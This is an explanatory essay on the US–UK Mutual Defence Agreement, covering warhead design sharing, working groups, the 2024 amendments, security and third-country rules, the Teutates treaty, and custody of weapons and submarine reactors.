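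A Yellow Sun bomb cost £1,200,000 with the Green Grass warhead and £500,000 with Red Snow, a reduction of almost 60 per cent. These figures cover only the bombs themselves. Britain also saved money on research and testing.

Time also mattered because Britain's equivalent device needed more development and more nuclear tests, and the three nuclear powers had agreed to pause testing from late 1958. This explanation comes from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, as Aldermaston is now called, in an account that the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Britain's Independent Deterrent* (2008). The Americans had already developed and tested their device.

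The British could not copy the American blueprints exactly. By the establishment's account, parts of the design failed to meet the requirements of the Ordnance Board, which approved munitions for the British forces. Engineers modified the design and held trials in Australia. The altered warhead no longer fitted the American bomb casing, so they had to put it in a much larger and heavier British one.

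Lewis heard a less flattering explanation in a talk at Aldermaston on the laboratory's history. He was told that Britain had been unable to make the Mark 28 to its original specifications, and that the designers had little confidence in the modified warhead without a nuclear test. Both claims are believable and consistent with the establishment's published account, but that account doesn't directly support either. It mentions the need for tests only in connection with the rival British device, and Lewis was recalling a talk about events fifty years earlier. Engineers may have changed some parts because British rules required it and others because British factories worked differently. Any change, whatever the reason, made the American test results a less certain guide to how the British warhead would perform.

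Sociologists of science distinguish between explicit and tacit knowledge, which helps to explain the difficulty. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define *explicit knowledge* as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". People can store it, copy it and send it in a document. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. It includes a machinist's feel for a difficult material and an engineer's sense of which departures from a drawing are harmless. People acquire it mostly by doing the work or by working beside someone who has it.

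The blueprints the Americans shared in Albuquerque were explicit knowledge. The people who drew them were writing for American factories, with American suppliers and working habits, and had no reason to write down what everyone there already knew. When the British changed the design, they needed to judge which features were essential and which were merely convenient for the Americans, and a drawing does not normally show the difference. Tacit knowledge does not fully explain what happened with Red Snow, because the Ordnance Board's rules would have forced some changes however skilled the engineers were. But it allowed the engineers to make those changes without ruining the weapon.

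Britain had people who could do this because it had been building bombs on its own since 1947. Congress wanted the substantial progress test to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but the laboratories, factories and trained staff that the Joint Committee looked for were also what a country needed to make good use of someone else's design.

The blueprints posed a risk even without the skills. According to Lewis, Red Snow entered service in 1961, about three years after the Albuquerque meeting. Britain could not have produced an equally good warhead in that time without either the design or a series of tests. A country with fewer skilled people would have needed longer, but it would still have started with a working design.

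### How the exchange runs today

People share tacit knowledge mainly by meeting, rather than through documents sent under a treaty. Most of the exchange takes place in *joint working groups* (JOWOGs), in which British and American specialists on one subject visit each other to compare their work. The defence minister James Arbuthnot called them "the focal points for technical exchanges" under the Agreement, in an answer printed in Hansard's *Mutual Defence Agreement*.

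A later defence minister, Lewis Moonie, gave Parliament a fuller picture, in Hansard's *Joint Working Groups*. Sixteen groups then existed. Their titles give a fair idea of what the exchange covers:

- **The weapons themselves:** nuclear warhead physics, nuclear weapons engineering, warhead electrical components, and the development of computer codes for weapons
- **Materials and production:** nuclear materials, non-nuclear materials, energetic materials (chiefly explosives), facilities, and manufacturing practices
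- **Effects and protection:** radiation simulation, the damage that nuclear weapons cause, and the hardening of aircraft, missiles and space systems against it
- **Supporting science:** computational technology and laboratory plasma physics
- **Emergencies:** warhead accidents and nuclear counter-terrorism

The groups on facilities and manufacturing practices deal with production, which is where the British had trouble with Red Snow. The groups are numbered as high as 43, so the two governments have probably closed or merged more than half of those they set up. Hansard (2003) lists subjects going back to 1973, including test diagnostics, the measurement of nuclear explosions. Arbuthnot's list still had a group on test monitoring, but Moonie's did not. Britain carried out its tests at the American site in Nevada from 1962 until President George H. W. Bush halted testing there in 1992, and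 neither country has exploded a nuclear weapon since.

Moonie also counted the meetings connected with the groups:

| Year | Meetings in the UK | Meetings in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 (from May) | 64 | 79 |
| 1998 | 78 | 148 |
| 1999 | 78 | 123 |
| 2000 | 66 | 116 |
| 2001 | 61 | 120 |

The two sides held 933 meetings in less than five years, or nearly four a week, more than 60 per cent of them in the United States. At that rate, the exchange had become routine since 1958, when arranging the first two meetings required a letter to the president. The count doesn't measure how much each side disclosed, and a meeting could have been anything from a conference to a short visit by a few engineers. The warhead physics group's meeting at Aldermaston in October 2000, to which Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all sent people, may have been one of the larger ones.

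The two countries can no longer settle a disagreement about a design with a nuclear test, so a second group of experts has become more valuable. Joe Pitt-Rashid, the Ministry of Defence's director of strategy and policy for nuclear matters, explained this to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee in October 2024. He said that very few people are qualified to work on these problems, and that it is hard to put a value on having two separate scientific communities that can each take a new look at the other's difficulties (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). This benefit depends on the two communities remaining partly separate, because Aldermaston's scientists would be less likely to notice an American mistake if they only copied American designs.

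The governments say they are keeping that separation in their newest weapons. The United States is designing the W93 warhead for its submarines, while Britain is designing a replacement for its current warhead. Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, called the projects "separate but parallel" in a 2023 speech quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*. Outsiders can't tell how much of one design will appear in the other.

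The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) groups the current work into three missions: nuclear weapons, naval propulsion and nuclear threat reduction, which means keeping nuclear materials away from terrorists and countering terrorism that involves weapons of mass destruction. The department's weapons priorities include restoring or modernizing the ability to experiment, model, design and produce, and expanding the specialized workforce. Some of this work aims to recover capabilities that both countries let decline after the Cold War. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords committee that Britain had put little pressure on its nuclear enterprise in the 1990s and 2000s and was now rebuilding it.

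### What the 2024 text added

The original Article II covered "classified information", which in 1958 meant anything either government had marked Confidential or higher. An amendment signed on 25 July 2024 replaced the whole article, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) has the new wording. The new article keeps both routes and the same rules about who decides, but its categories of information are much more explicit. The definitions below come from the consolidated text in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*.

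| Category named in Article II | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Atomic Information | American Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data (a related category, mostly about the military use of weapons), and British ATOMIC information |
| Other Classified Information | Related secrets that are not atomic, such as other national security information |
| Controlled Unclassified Information | Information that is not secret but that law or government policy requires officials to protect |
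| Export-controlled technical data and technology | Material that either country's export rules cover |
| Sensitive Nuclear Technology | Unpublished information, not classified, that is important to enriching uranium, reprocessing nuclear fuel or producing heavy water |
| Controlled Nuclear Information | Unclassified information that the US government protects under two sections of the Atomic Energy Act |

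The 2024 amendment edits existing definitions of the last two categories, so they were already in the Agreement. It adds and defines a new category, Controlled Unclassified Information. Paragraph B now also names the properties of special nuclear material and the technology for producing and processing it. That settles any doubt about whether a method of making plutonium counts as information "concerning atomic weapons", the phrase used in 1958. The purposes in paragraph A now expressly include nuclear threat reduction and the security of each country's weapons laboratories, factories and staff.

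British officials played all this down. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* attributes the Article II changes to "updated terminology and classification language", and Pitt-Rashid told the Lords much the same. The US Department of Energy put it a little more strongly in its summary, describing the amendment as clarifying which levels and types of information the two countries may exchange.

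For secret information about weapons, the officials are probably right, since the 1958 wording was already broad enough to cover blueprints for hydrogen bombs. The change matters more for material that isn't secret. Engineers who build a warhead or a reactor need many ordinary specifications and software tools, and export rules may restrict these even when no one has classified them. The original wording of Article II did not cover such material, so exchanging it would have needed some other legal arrangement. The two countries can now exchange it under the same treaty as the secret information it supports.

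A new paragraph C also confirms the originating party's wide discretion by requiring it to apply its own internal processes before it shares anything, on top of the Agreement's other conditions. Even if the two governments agree that Britain needs a piece of information, they may therefore still have to wait for an American department to clear it.

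## Security conditions on shared information

Once an American department has cleared a warhead design and sent it to Aldermaston, the United States depends on the British to keep it secret. Articles IV to IX of the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement set out what each government must do with the information it receives, so the United States must protect British designs with the same care. The United Nations Treaty Series has the 1958 text, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials has the text as amended in 2024.

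### How the recipient must protect information

Article VI requires "full security protection" for classified information, under both countries' laws and separate security arrangements between them. The treaty does not define this phrase and leaves details such as vetting, storage and computer systems to those laws and arrangements.

Under the Agreement, neither government may let its standards for protecting shared secrets fall below those in the security arrangements that applied when the Agreement came into force, in August 1958. The 2024 amendment kept this minimum and did not change the date. The minimum preserves safeguards that were normal in 1958 but does little to protect computer networks, which hardly existed then. Protection against newer threats has to come from later arrangements and each country's own rules.

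For information that is sensitive but not secret, the recipient must provide at least as much protection as the originating party does, so if the United States tightens its handling of some export-controlled software, Britain has to match it. The 2014 text of the agreement, as published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, already applied this rule to two categories of nuclear information. The 2024 amendment extended it to export-controlled and other protected material.

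Different national markings cause a smaller problem. Britain marks some less sensitive documents OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, and the Agreement now treats these as classified. The lowest US classification, Confidential, is stricter. American officials might protect a British document too little if they treated it as an ordinary office paper, or make it needlessly hard to use if they treated it as Confidential. The 2024 text therefore leaves the procedures for these documents to a separate instrument between the two governments.

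The originating party may limit how widely the recipient distributes any item, specify the categories of people who may see it, and impose any other restrictions it considers necessary. The United States could, for example, send Aldermaston a design that only the physicists working on one warhead may read. Other British officials could not see it, even if they had clearance for equally secret work. This gives the originating party considerable control over information it has already shared, but an engineer who could have used the design may never learn that it exists.

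Article VIII requires the two governments to maintain agreed policies on classification. Without them, Britain might decide that a fact about an American weapon no longer needed protection and publish it, and the United States could not make it secret again. The amended article calls these policies "information-security policies" and lets the governments update the names of their classification markings by written agreement, without amending the treaty. The change is sensible because the lowest British marking in the treaty's definition of classified information was Confidential in 1958, Restricted in 2014 and OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE in 2024.

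Article VI also covers nuclear material and equipment. The 1958 version put them under the same general duty of protection as secrets. By 2014 the article also required adequate physical security, and it required recipients to account for nuclear material for as long as they have it. Accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because less remains in the store, but it works less well for information, which can be copied without removing the original.

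### Use, inventions and publication

Under Article V, the recipient may use what it receives only for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interests, unless the Agreement specifically allows another use or the governments agree on a civil use. For example, a British company could not use an American secret to build a commercial product unless both governments agreed.

Under Article IV, the recipient gets no guarantee of accuracy and is responsible for how it uses what it receives. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's text of the 2024 amendment adds a waiver of the recipient's claims against the originating party and its employees, except claims under a contract.

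Britain's position improved in one respect. Since 1958, Article III had required Britain to cover any US liability arising from submarine reactors and parts after they left American territory, including liability for third-party claims. The 2024 version omits this requirement, and the new waiver covers only the recipient's own claims. The treaty therefore no longer obliges Britain to pay if an injured shipyard worker sues the US government over a reactor part, although a sales contract could still require it to.

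Article IX covers inventions that use shared secrets. A patent normally gives an inventor exclusive rights in exchange for a public description of the invention, so the governments had to settle both who owns these inventions and how to keep them secret. If a British government engineer uses American information to invent a better component, Britain must transfer the American patent rights to the US government, but it keeps a free licence for its own governmental purposes and for mutual defence. Britain keeps the patent rights in other countries and gives the United States a similar free licence. The same rules apply in reverse if an American invents something with British information.

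The licences extend to all purposes, including commercial ones, for inventions that are mainly useful for making or using nuclear material or atomic energy, if the inventor made them before the information became available for civil use. Under these rules, neither government can improve on the other's secrets and then charge the other for using the improvement in its own defence.

Patent applications could reveal secrets, so the two governments must agree on procedures for filing them and issue secrecy orders where necessary. They must also agree before anyone files in a third country.

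The 2024 text requires anyone who wants to publish work that uses or derives from shared information to put it through both governments' review processes first. The original treaty had no such review, but it already prohibited giving classified information to unauthorized people, which would have ruled out publishing the secrets themselves. The new clause matters most for derived work and unclassified material, since an author may not realize that either is sensitive. For example, a physicist's article might quote no American documents but still reveal something about an American design through the problem it solves or the values it assumes.

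### How each government knows that the other complies

The treaty gives neither government a right to inspect the other's laboratories, offices or security files, though the separate security arrangements may provide for visits or checks. The 1958 text has no procedure for disputes. The current text requires the governments to settle disagreements by consultation, "without recourse to any dispute settlement mechanisms", so neither can take the other to a court or an arbitrator under the treaty.

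The originating party can also stop sharing. If the United States lost confidence in British security, it could use its discretion under Articles I and II to withhold the next design, without proving that Britain had broken any rule. This gives both governments a strong reason to be careful, but withholding future designs cannot undo a leak.

Contact between the two countries' specialists probably also helps expose lax security. They often meet at each other's sites under Article VI, which requires the countries to exchange information through agreed channels. An American visitor to Aldermaston is likely to notice if people there handle secrets carelessly. But these meetings are for technical work rather than for auditing security, and the hosts control most of what visitors see.

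American confidence in British vetting had been low after the spy cases. During the war, the British had certified that Klaus Fuchs could be trusted, and the Americans accepted this without further inquiry. MI5, the security service, had concerns about Fuchs, but he got his British clearance after Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited him, vouched for him (Kassimeris and Price, *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, 2023).

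According to Kassimeris and Price, Attlee's government realized after Fuchs's arrest in 1950 that it had to prove to the Americans that it took security seriously. It moved to introduce *positive vetting* for people in atomic work, in which investigators inquire into a person's life and associations rather than only checking existing files for anything against them. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, argues that Britain's security measures began as a way to protect its own secrets and later became part of an effort to convince the Americans that American secrets would be safe too.

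Accounts differ on how much damage Britain had to repair after the Fuchs case. The UK Government's *What's the context?* (2020) says the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, although it led to the suspension of talks with the United States and Canada. Kassimeris and Price consider its effect on relations hugely detrimental. The government's view is right about the law, since the McMahon Act had already banned most sharing, but it understates the loss of trust, which made the ban harder to lift.

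In November 1950 an MP named de Chair suggested that Britain, the United States and Canada set up a joint security board to harmonize their screening of atomic scientists. He was worried about the strain caused by the cases of Fuchs and Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist from Britain's atomic programme, who had just disappeared to the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1950). The 1958 treaty did not create such a board.

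American officials examined the British system themselves. In the spring of 1956, a Captain Waters gave the Atomic Energy Commission a favourable report on his recent survey of British security, according to minutes in ICAAD's collection. Commissioner Thomas Murray then asked how the FBI thought the British system compared with the American one. Congress was not satisfied either, and doubts about British security contributed to the failure of that June's submarine agreement.

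### Passing information to other countries

The *third-country rule* in Article VII forbids the recipient from sharing what it has received with any other country or international organization without the originating party's permission. Britain and the United States may still work with other allies on defence, provided they respect this limit.

The 1958 version had two exceptions. The recipient could share information with a third country if the originating party authorized it, or if the originating party had told the recipient that it had already given that country the same information or approved its release there. On its face, this allowed an American president to let Britain give a third country information that American law would have stopped the United States from giving directly.

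The version in force by 2014 closed that gap. Before authorizing Britain to share a design with France, for instance, the United States must complete every legal step it would need to share the design with France directly. Sharing through Britain therefore can't bypass the substantial progress test or the review by Congress. The 2024 amendment extended the rule to all shared information, including unclassified material.

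Britain may still share information with a third country if the United States has told Britain that it has already given that country the information. A newspaper report or a hint from a French scientist would not be enough. The current article also has an exception for nuclear material that has become mixed with the recipient's own. The recipient may transfer some of the mixture if it keeps an amount equal to what it received.

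The rule against passing on shared information without the supplier's permission can restrict a large part of a recipient's own programme. The CIA's *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), a secret intelligence estimate, said that Britain had not made its sensitive nuclear and missile technology available to outsiders, in many cases because the technology was based on what Britain had received from the United States and "could not legitimately be passed on without US permission".

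This was an American assessment of how weapons spread, not a legal opinion on the treaty. Article VII covers information that the originating party has made available, but does not expressly mention work derived from that information. The difference may be small in practice, because British engineers could hardly explain an adapted American warhead without revealing the original design. The word "legitimately" also reflects a limit of the rule, since British scientists knew enough to help another country even if the agreement prohibited it.

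Britain had reasons for restraint besides the third-country rule. The CIA noted that Britain liked having a weapon that few others possessed, had campaigned for controls on its spread, and had no close ally with a pressing need for one. The CIA also judged that France would probably sell nuclear technology to the right buyer at the right price. That would have given Washington a reason to care about anything Britain might tell the French. By then the United States was itself secretly helping France. The third-country rule did not prevent this, because it restricts only information that a government has received from its partner.

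### The Teutates treaty with France

In 2010 Britain and France agreed to share facilities for checking the safety and reliability of their warheads without nuclear tests. The programme, called Teutates, has an experimental facility, EPURE, at Valduc in eastern France and a technology development centre at Aldermaston. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2012) sets out the terms.

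At EPURE, which France and Britain share, each country can carry out its national experiments "without scrutiny" from the other. France owns and operates the building, but only British staff may work in the British area, and visitors need approval from the British security authority. Waste from British trials returns to Britain unless the two governments agree otherwise.

Safety required some exceptions to this separation. French safety rules apply at Valduc, so the British nuclear safety regulator has to confirm that British trials comply with them, and the two countries' regulators inspect jointly. At Aldermaston, the British and French teams mostly use shared areas, since they have less to keep from each other at a centre that develops equipment for EPURE and does not use fissile material in its experiments.

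The treaty also allows Britain and France to exchange classified information on the safety and security of nuclear weapons, the certification of their stockpiles, and nuclear terrorism. Article 9 provides that none of this affects either country's obligations under other nuclear agreements. It doesn't name these agreements, but they clearly include the US–UK one. Article 12 requires written permission from the owner of any intellectual property rights in a piece of information before either country can release it, even if the owner is not a party to the treaty. This would protect American rights-holders.

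Exchanges under the treaty follow a 2008 agreement on protecting classified information. In the UK Government's text, the three highest British classifications have French equivalents, but "UK RESTRICTED" does not. France protects documents with that marking under its rules for sensitive material that is not a defence secret. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE documents pose a similar problem for the United States.

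Jeffrey Lewis, writing in Arms Control Wonk (*Par TEUTATES!*, 2010), was struck by the effort that had gone into keeping the two teams' information apart. He also pointed out that the United States and France had secretly agreed in June 1996 to share computer data from simulated nuclear explosions, and he thought this had freed Britain to share more with France. This fits the third-country rule, which lets Britain share with France what France has already received from the United States. But the 1996 agreement alone would not have been enough, since the United States also had to tell Britain exactly what it had given France.

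The separate areas are what one would expect if Britain was protecting American secrets, but they do not prove it, because France had its own secrets and has the same right to exclude the British from its part of EPURE. 10 Downing Street's *UK–France Summit 2010 Declaration on Defence and Security Co-operation* (2010) promised that the work would be "in full compliance with our international obligations", but those include treaties on nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as Britain's agreement with the United States.

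### Leaks since 1958

At least one spy case involved a submarine with an American reactor supplied under the Agreement. In January 1961, British police broke up a Soviet spy ring that had been stealing secrets from a naval research establishment at Portland, on the south coast of England. The material they seized included details of the submarine, HMS Dreadnought, which was Britain's first nuclear submarine. This does not establish that the spies obtained any American reactor secrets, since the details could have concerned the submarine's other technology.

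Information can also leak from the country that shared it. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that China had stolen information on several American warheads, including the W76. Other experts disputed how much China had learned. Some evidence suggests that Britain's Trident warhead resembles or derives from the W76, so a theft from an American laboratory could expose a British weapon too. Article VI would not help Britain much in such a case, because it requires the United States to protect what it receives from Britain, not its own designs.

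Secrecy makes it impossible to judge the Agreement's record from public cases alone. A government that discovers a leak may keep quiet to avoid alarming its ally or confirming to an adversary that the stolen information is genuine. Other leaks may go undiscovered. Fuchs was passing documents to the Soviet Union by 1944. According to Kassimeris and Price, MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers. The British did not identify him as a spy until 1949.

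## Custody of parts, materials, reactors and complete weapons

Physical objects are easier to control than information, because each one is in a single place, where a government can guard it, count it or take it home. If the United States fell out with Britain, it could ask for its drawings back, but the physicists at Aldermaston would still know what was in them. The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement doesn't require either government to return anything if the treaty ends, but it keeps the duties of secrecy in force.

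*Custody* of an item means possessing and guarding it, which is separate from owning it or having the authority to use it. A left-luggage office, for example, has custody of a suitcase that it doesn't own and may not open. Ownership of a nuclear weapon, custody of it and the authority to use it may lie with different governments. In the late 1950s, British bombers stood ready to carry bombs that the United States owned and American airmen guarded, and the bombers could not take off with them until the US president agreed.

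### Parts and materials

Article III bis, added in 1959, covers the transfer of parts and materials. Under the current text, as compiled by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the United States "shall transfer" *non-nuclear parts* of atomic weapons to Britain to improve its training and operational readiness. These parts are designed specially for nuclear weapons and contain no plutonium or enriched uranium. An ordinary bolt doesn't count, because many other products use it. The article also covers secret equipment from other parts of a weapons system, which allies without nuclear weapons may also receive.

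The United States can transfer nuclear material to Britain for use in weapons, or for research on them, only if it determines that Britain needs the material to improve its weapons work. The same test applies to design information, but not to enriched uranium for military purposes or special nuclear material for military reactors.

The treaty says the United States "shall transfer" items to Britain in quantities, at times and on terms "as may be agreed", so the United States can hold back a shipment by not agreeing to it. The treaty does not specify who owns a part after a transfer, so the two governments can settle this in each deal. Britain has a matching duty to supply material and equipment to the United States for military purposes, and it has sent plutonium under this arrangement.

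The recipient may use material only for the purpose for which it received it. This rule is hard to apply to plutonium or uranium, because once a recipient has blended a shipment into its own stock, nobody can tell which part came from where. The treaty therefore restricts an amount of material rather than the particular material supplied, as it does for transfers to third countries. For example, if the United States sends Britain ten kilograms of uranium for submarine fuel and Britain mixes it with its own, Britain may use the mixture for something else if it keeps ten kilograms of its own uranium for submarine fuel.

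Britain must also account for any new nuclear material it makes with American supplies, such as the plutonium produced when a British reactor burns American uranium. These rules work because one kilogram of a material can replace another. They would make no sense for a warhead design, because a recipient can't make up for misusing one secret by setting aside another.

Another clause requires Britain to tell the American government before buying weapons components or materials from any source in the United States, including private suppliers. American officials can then check whether the order uses shared secrets and complies with American law. Without this clause, the British might take an American drawing to an American manufacturer and obtain a part that the American government had not agreed to supply.

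In July 2024 the Nuclear Information Service's *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024) reported that the United States had sent Britain 955 non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons in the years 2020–2023. The figure is correct. It matches the annual totals that the Ministry of Defence (2024) released that April in reply to a freedom of information request:

| Year | Items from the US to the UK | Items from the UK to the US |
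|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 128 | 14 |
| 2021 | 271 | 25 |
| 2022 | 302 | 31 |
| 2023 | 254 | 38 |
| Total | 955 | 108 |

The ministry counted parts of "nuclear weapons and weapons systems", so some of the 955 may come from equipment outside the weapon itself. It also counted items individually, so a small connector and a large assembly would each add one to the total. The requester had also asked what the parts were for, but the ministry replied that finding out would exceed the cost limit for such requests and that it might have to withhold the answer anyway. The figures show that parts regularly cross the Atlantic in both directions, but nobody can use them to work out how much of a British warhead is American.

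### The ban on transferring complete weapons

Under Article V.B, "there will be no transfer by either Party of atomic weapons". This ban applies to both British and American weapons and has no exceptions.

The ban's scope depends on the treaty's definition of an atomic weapon, which is a device that uses atomic energy and is mainly meant to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The definition excludes whatever carries or propels the device, provided the two can be separated. The ban therefore covers bombs and warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them.

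The treaty doesn't limit how many parts the United States may send Britain, or how close those parts may bring it to a finished weapon. The United States could supply the drawings for a warhead, many of its non-nuclear parts and the plutonium. However, a component made of plutonium doesn't count as a non-nuclear part, and the ban on transferring complete weapons means Britain has to finish the weapon itself. Britain has the laboratories and factories to manage this. The ban would matter far more to a country without them, but such a country would fail the substantial progress test and so could not receive the parts or the plutonium.

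The ban also does not stop the United States from keeping its own weapons in Britain under its own guard. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) distinguishes two kinds of treaty. A *cooperation agreement*, such as the US–UK one, covers the exchange of atomic information and sometimes materials. A *stockpile agreement* sets the rules for bringing American weapons into an ally's territory, storing and guarding them there, and releasing them to the ally's forces.

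### American weapons with British forces

American bombs were on British airfields before Britain received American bomb designs. In the mid-1950s the RAF was receiving V-bombers faster than British factories could make bombs for them. It had only ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956. The United States agreed under *Project E* to supply bombs until Britain had made enough of its own. The two governments settled the details in 1957.

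American airmen stored the bombs in locked compounds on the same bases as the British aircraft. They did all the maintenance and preparation, and British staff could not enter the compounds. In an emergency, the Americans would hand over the bombs only after the president decided to release them.

The handover added ten minutes to the time RAF bombers needed to take off, a serious delay when they might have had only minutes of warning. The RAF also wanted to scatter its bombers among many airfields in a crisis so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all, but it could not scatter those that relied on Project E because their bombs had to stay with the American guards.

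Half of the planned 144 V-bombers were to carry American bombs. After the Mutual Defence Agreement, the United States offered much more powerful ones, and the Treasury asked whether Britain could now stop making its own. Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Defence, and Dermot Boyle, the head of the RAF, thought Britain had to be able to start a nuclear war by itself, which it could not do if half the force needed American permission. In July 1960 the Air Council, which ran the RAF, decided to phase out the American bombs by the end of 1962. V-bombers assigned to NATO kept theirs until 1965, and the British Army in Germany relied on American warheads for its missiles and artillery until the early 1990s.

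The arrangement had served its purpose, despite the main drawback that Sandys and Boyle had identified. Britain got a much larger nuclear force several years before it could have built one, and the United States provided it without handing over any weapons in peacetime.

From 1959 to 1963, British RAF crews operated sixty Thor missiles with American warheads from old wartime airfields in England. Each missile had a *dual-key* system. The RAF held one key and an American officer held the other, so neither government could launch a missile alone.

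Both arrangements gave each government a veto, but the American veto applied at different times. The president had to decide whether to release a Project E bomb before the handover, and once a British crew had taken off with it, no American had physical control of it. With Thor, the American officer could prevent a launch until the last moment. The dual key therefore gave the United States firmer control, although it worked only while the missile stayed at a base with the officer present.

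Britain is now preparing to carry American nuclear bombs on British aircraft, as it did under Project E. In 2025 the government announced that it would join NATO's nuclear mission and buy F-35A fighters, which can carry the American B61-12 bomb. *Smoke and mirrors* (2025), by Nukewatch UK and Nuclear Information Service, examines the decision and the practical steps it requires.

### Trident

Britain's nuclear force consists of submarines with American missiles and British warheads. This arrangement goes back to 1962, when the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain had planned to buy for its V-bombers. Macmillan met President Kennedy at Nassau that December and asked for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, instead.

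The Americans wanted the British submarines to join a proposed multinational force, but Macmillan got a looser condition. Britain would use the missiles to defend the Western alliance, except where its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. This gave the United States an assurance about how Britain would use the missiles but no veto. Under the Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963, the United States sold Britain the missiles, launch tubes and fire-control equipment, and Britain built the submarines and warheads. In 1982 the two governments extended the arrangement to Trident, which Britain still uses.

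This sale doesn't break the ban in Article V.B, because a missile without its warhead isn't an atomic weapon under the treaty. The United States could therefore sell Britain the missile, but the warhead had to be British.

Britain has rights to a certain number of Trident missiles from a pool that it shares with the US Navy at Kings Bay, Georgia, but it doesn't own particular missiles. British submarines collect missiles there and bring them back for servicing, and they may leave with different ones. This entitlement to a quantity rather than to specific items resembles the rule on mixed nuclear material. Britain makes and keeps its own warheads and fits them to the missiles itself.

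The Royal Navy has custody of both missiles and warheads on patrol, and no American officer on board holds a second key. Joe Pitt-Rashid of the Ministry of Defence told the International Agreements Committee in 2024 that the force was "at the sole discretion" of the prime minister.

| Weapon | Who owned the warhead | Who guarded it | Who had to agree to its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project E bomb | United States | American airmen, until release | The president before the handover, and Britain |
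| Thor missile | United States | Americans at a British base | Both governments at launch |
| Trident missile on a British submarine | Britain | Royal Navy | The British prime minister |

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which wants Britain to give up its nuclear weapons, rejects the claim of independence. Its *We need an independent defence policy* (2017) calls the system "entirely dependent on the United States", both technically and politically. Lord Howell similarly suggested to Pitt-Rashid in 2024 that the force would not work at all without American parts. Pitt-Rashid replied that doing without them would probably be more expensive and, in some respects, more complex.

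The prime minister could order a launch against American wishes, and the United States would have no key to withhold, so it is an overstatement to describe Britain as "entirely dependent". But Britain relies on American facilities to service its missiles, and the authority to fire them would be of little use if they no longer worked. The Ministry of Defence calls the deterrent "operationally independent", which is accurate if it refers to the decision to fire but would be misleading as a description of how Britain keeps the force in service.

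### Reactors made by companies

Governments hold nuclear weapons, but private companies make much of the related equipment. In 1958 the United States had to decide how to let an American company sell Britain a classified nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine.

In its June 1958 report on the bill to amend the Atomic Energy Act, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy revealed that Britain wanted an American reactor for its first nuclear submarine. According to the news agency report *Submarine Engine* in Papers Past, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had asked for a change in the bill two weeks earlier to allow the sale. He said a British firm would buy the reactor from an American firm under a commercial contract.

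Under Article III of the 1958 Agreement, in the text printed by the United Nations, the US government would authorize "a person" to sell Britain one complete submarine propulsion plant with spare parts. A company can be a person in law, and the seller was Westinghouse, which built reactors for the US Navy. Westinghouse could also give Britain the secret information needed to design, manufacture and operate such a plant, and American suppliers could provide replacement fuel for ten years. Eisenhower approved the transfer of one plant and ten years' fuel, and determined that it posed no unreasonable risk.

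The sale gave Britain custody and ownership of the reactor and the authority to run it. The United States had no guards on board and held no key needed to operate the reactor. Its only remaining control was through the treaty's general rules, such as the ban on passing the reactor or its secrets to a third country.

Britain put the reactor into HMS Dreadnought, and the know-how passed to Rolls-Royce, which has built the reactors for British nuclear submarines ever since. Limiting the sale to one plant therefore did little to limit how many submarines Britain could build. If Westinghouse had sold the reactor without the knowledge behind it, Britain would have needed either another American reactor for its next submarine or more time and money to develop its own. It would probably have succeeded eventually, because it had already begun research on naval reactors.

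The treaty binds governments, so each must make its own companies comply. Article VI forbids a recipient, or "persons under its jurisdiction", from passing shared information or equipment to anyone unauthorized. So Britain would have been answerable to the United States if Rolls-Royce had given away reactor secrets.

Article III, as amended in 2024, allows sales to the other government or to "persons designated" by it. Lord Etherton asked Pitt-Rashid whether this was new and whether it created a security risk, and Pitt-Rashid did not know. The 1958 text already let the seller deal with the British government's "agent", so the idea was not entirely new. The larger change is that Britain may now supply naval reactors to the United States as well, though Pitt-Rashid said there were no current plans to do so.

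If both governments agree, the United States can also recover some of the fuel it has sold by reprocessing used reactor fuel in its own plants and buying back the enriched uranium. It could not recover the know-how that came with the first reactor, which Rolls-Royce went on to build upon.

Australia is to receive submarine reactors on much tighter terms under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States. Commodore Paul Carter, who helps to run the programme at the Ministry of Defence, described the plan to the International Agreements Committee in October 2024. The United States would sell Australia three complete Virginia-class submarines. Rolls-Royce would make the reactors for the submarines that Australia plans to build in Adelaide, and Britain would deliver each reactor as a "fully built power module".

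Carter said that the Australians would not have access to the fuel inside the module and should not need it. They would have to understand the reactor well enough to operate it safely, and could call on British and American experts for help. They would also have to dispose of the reactor safely at the end of its life.

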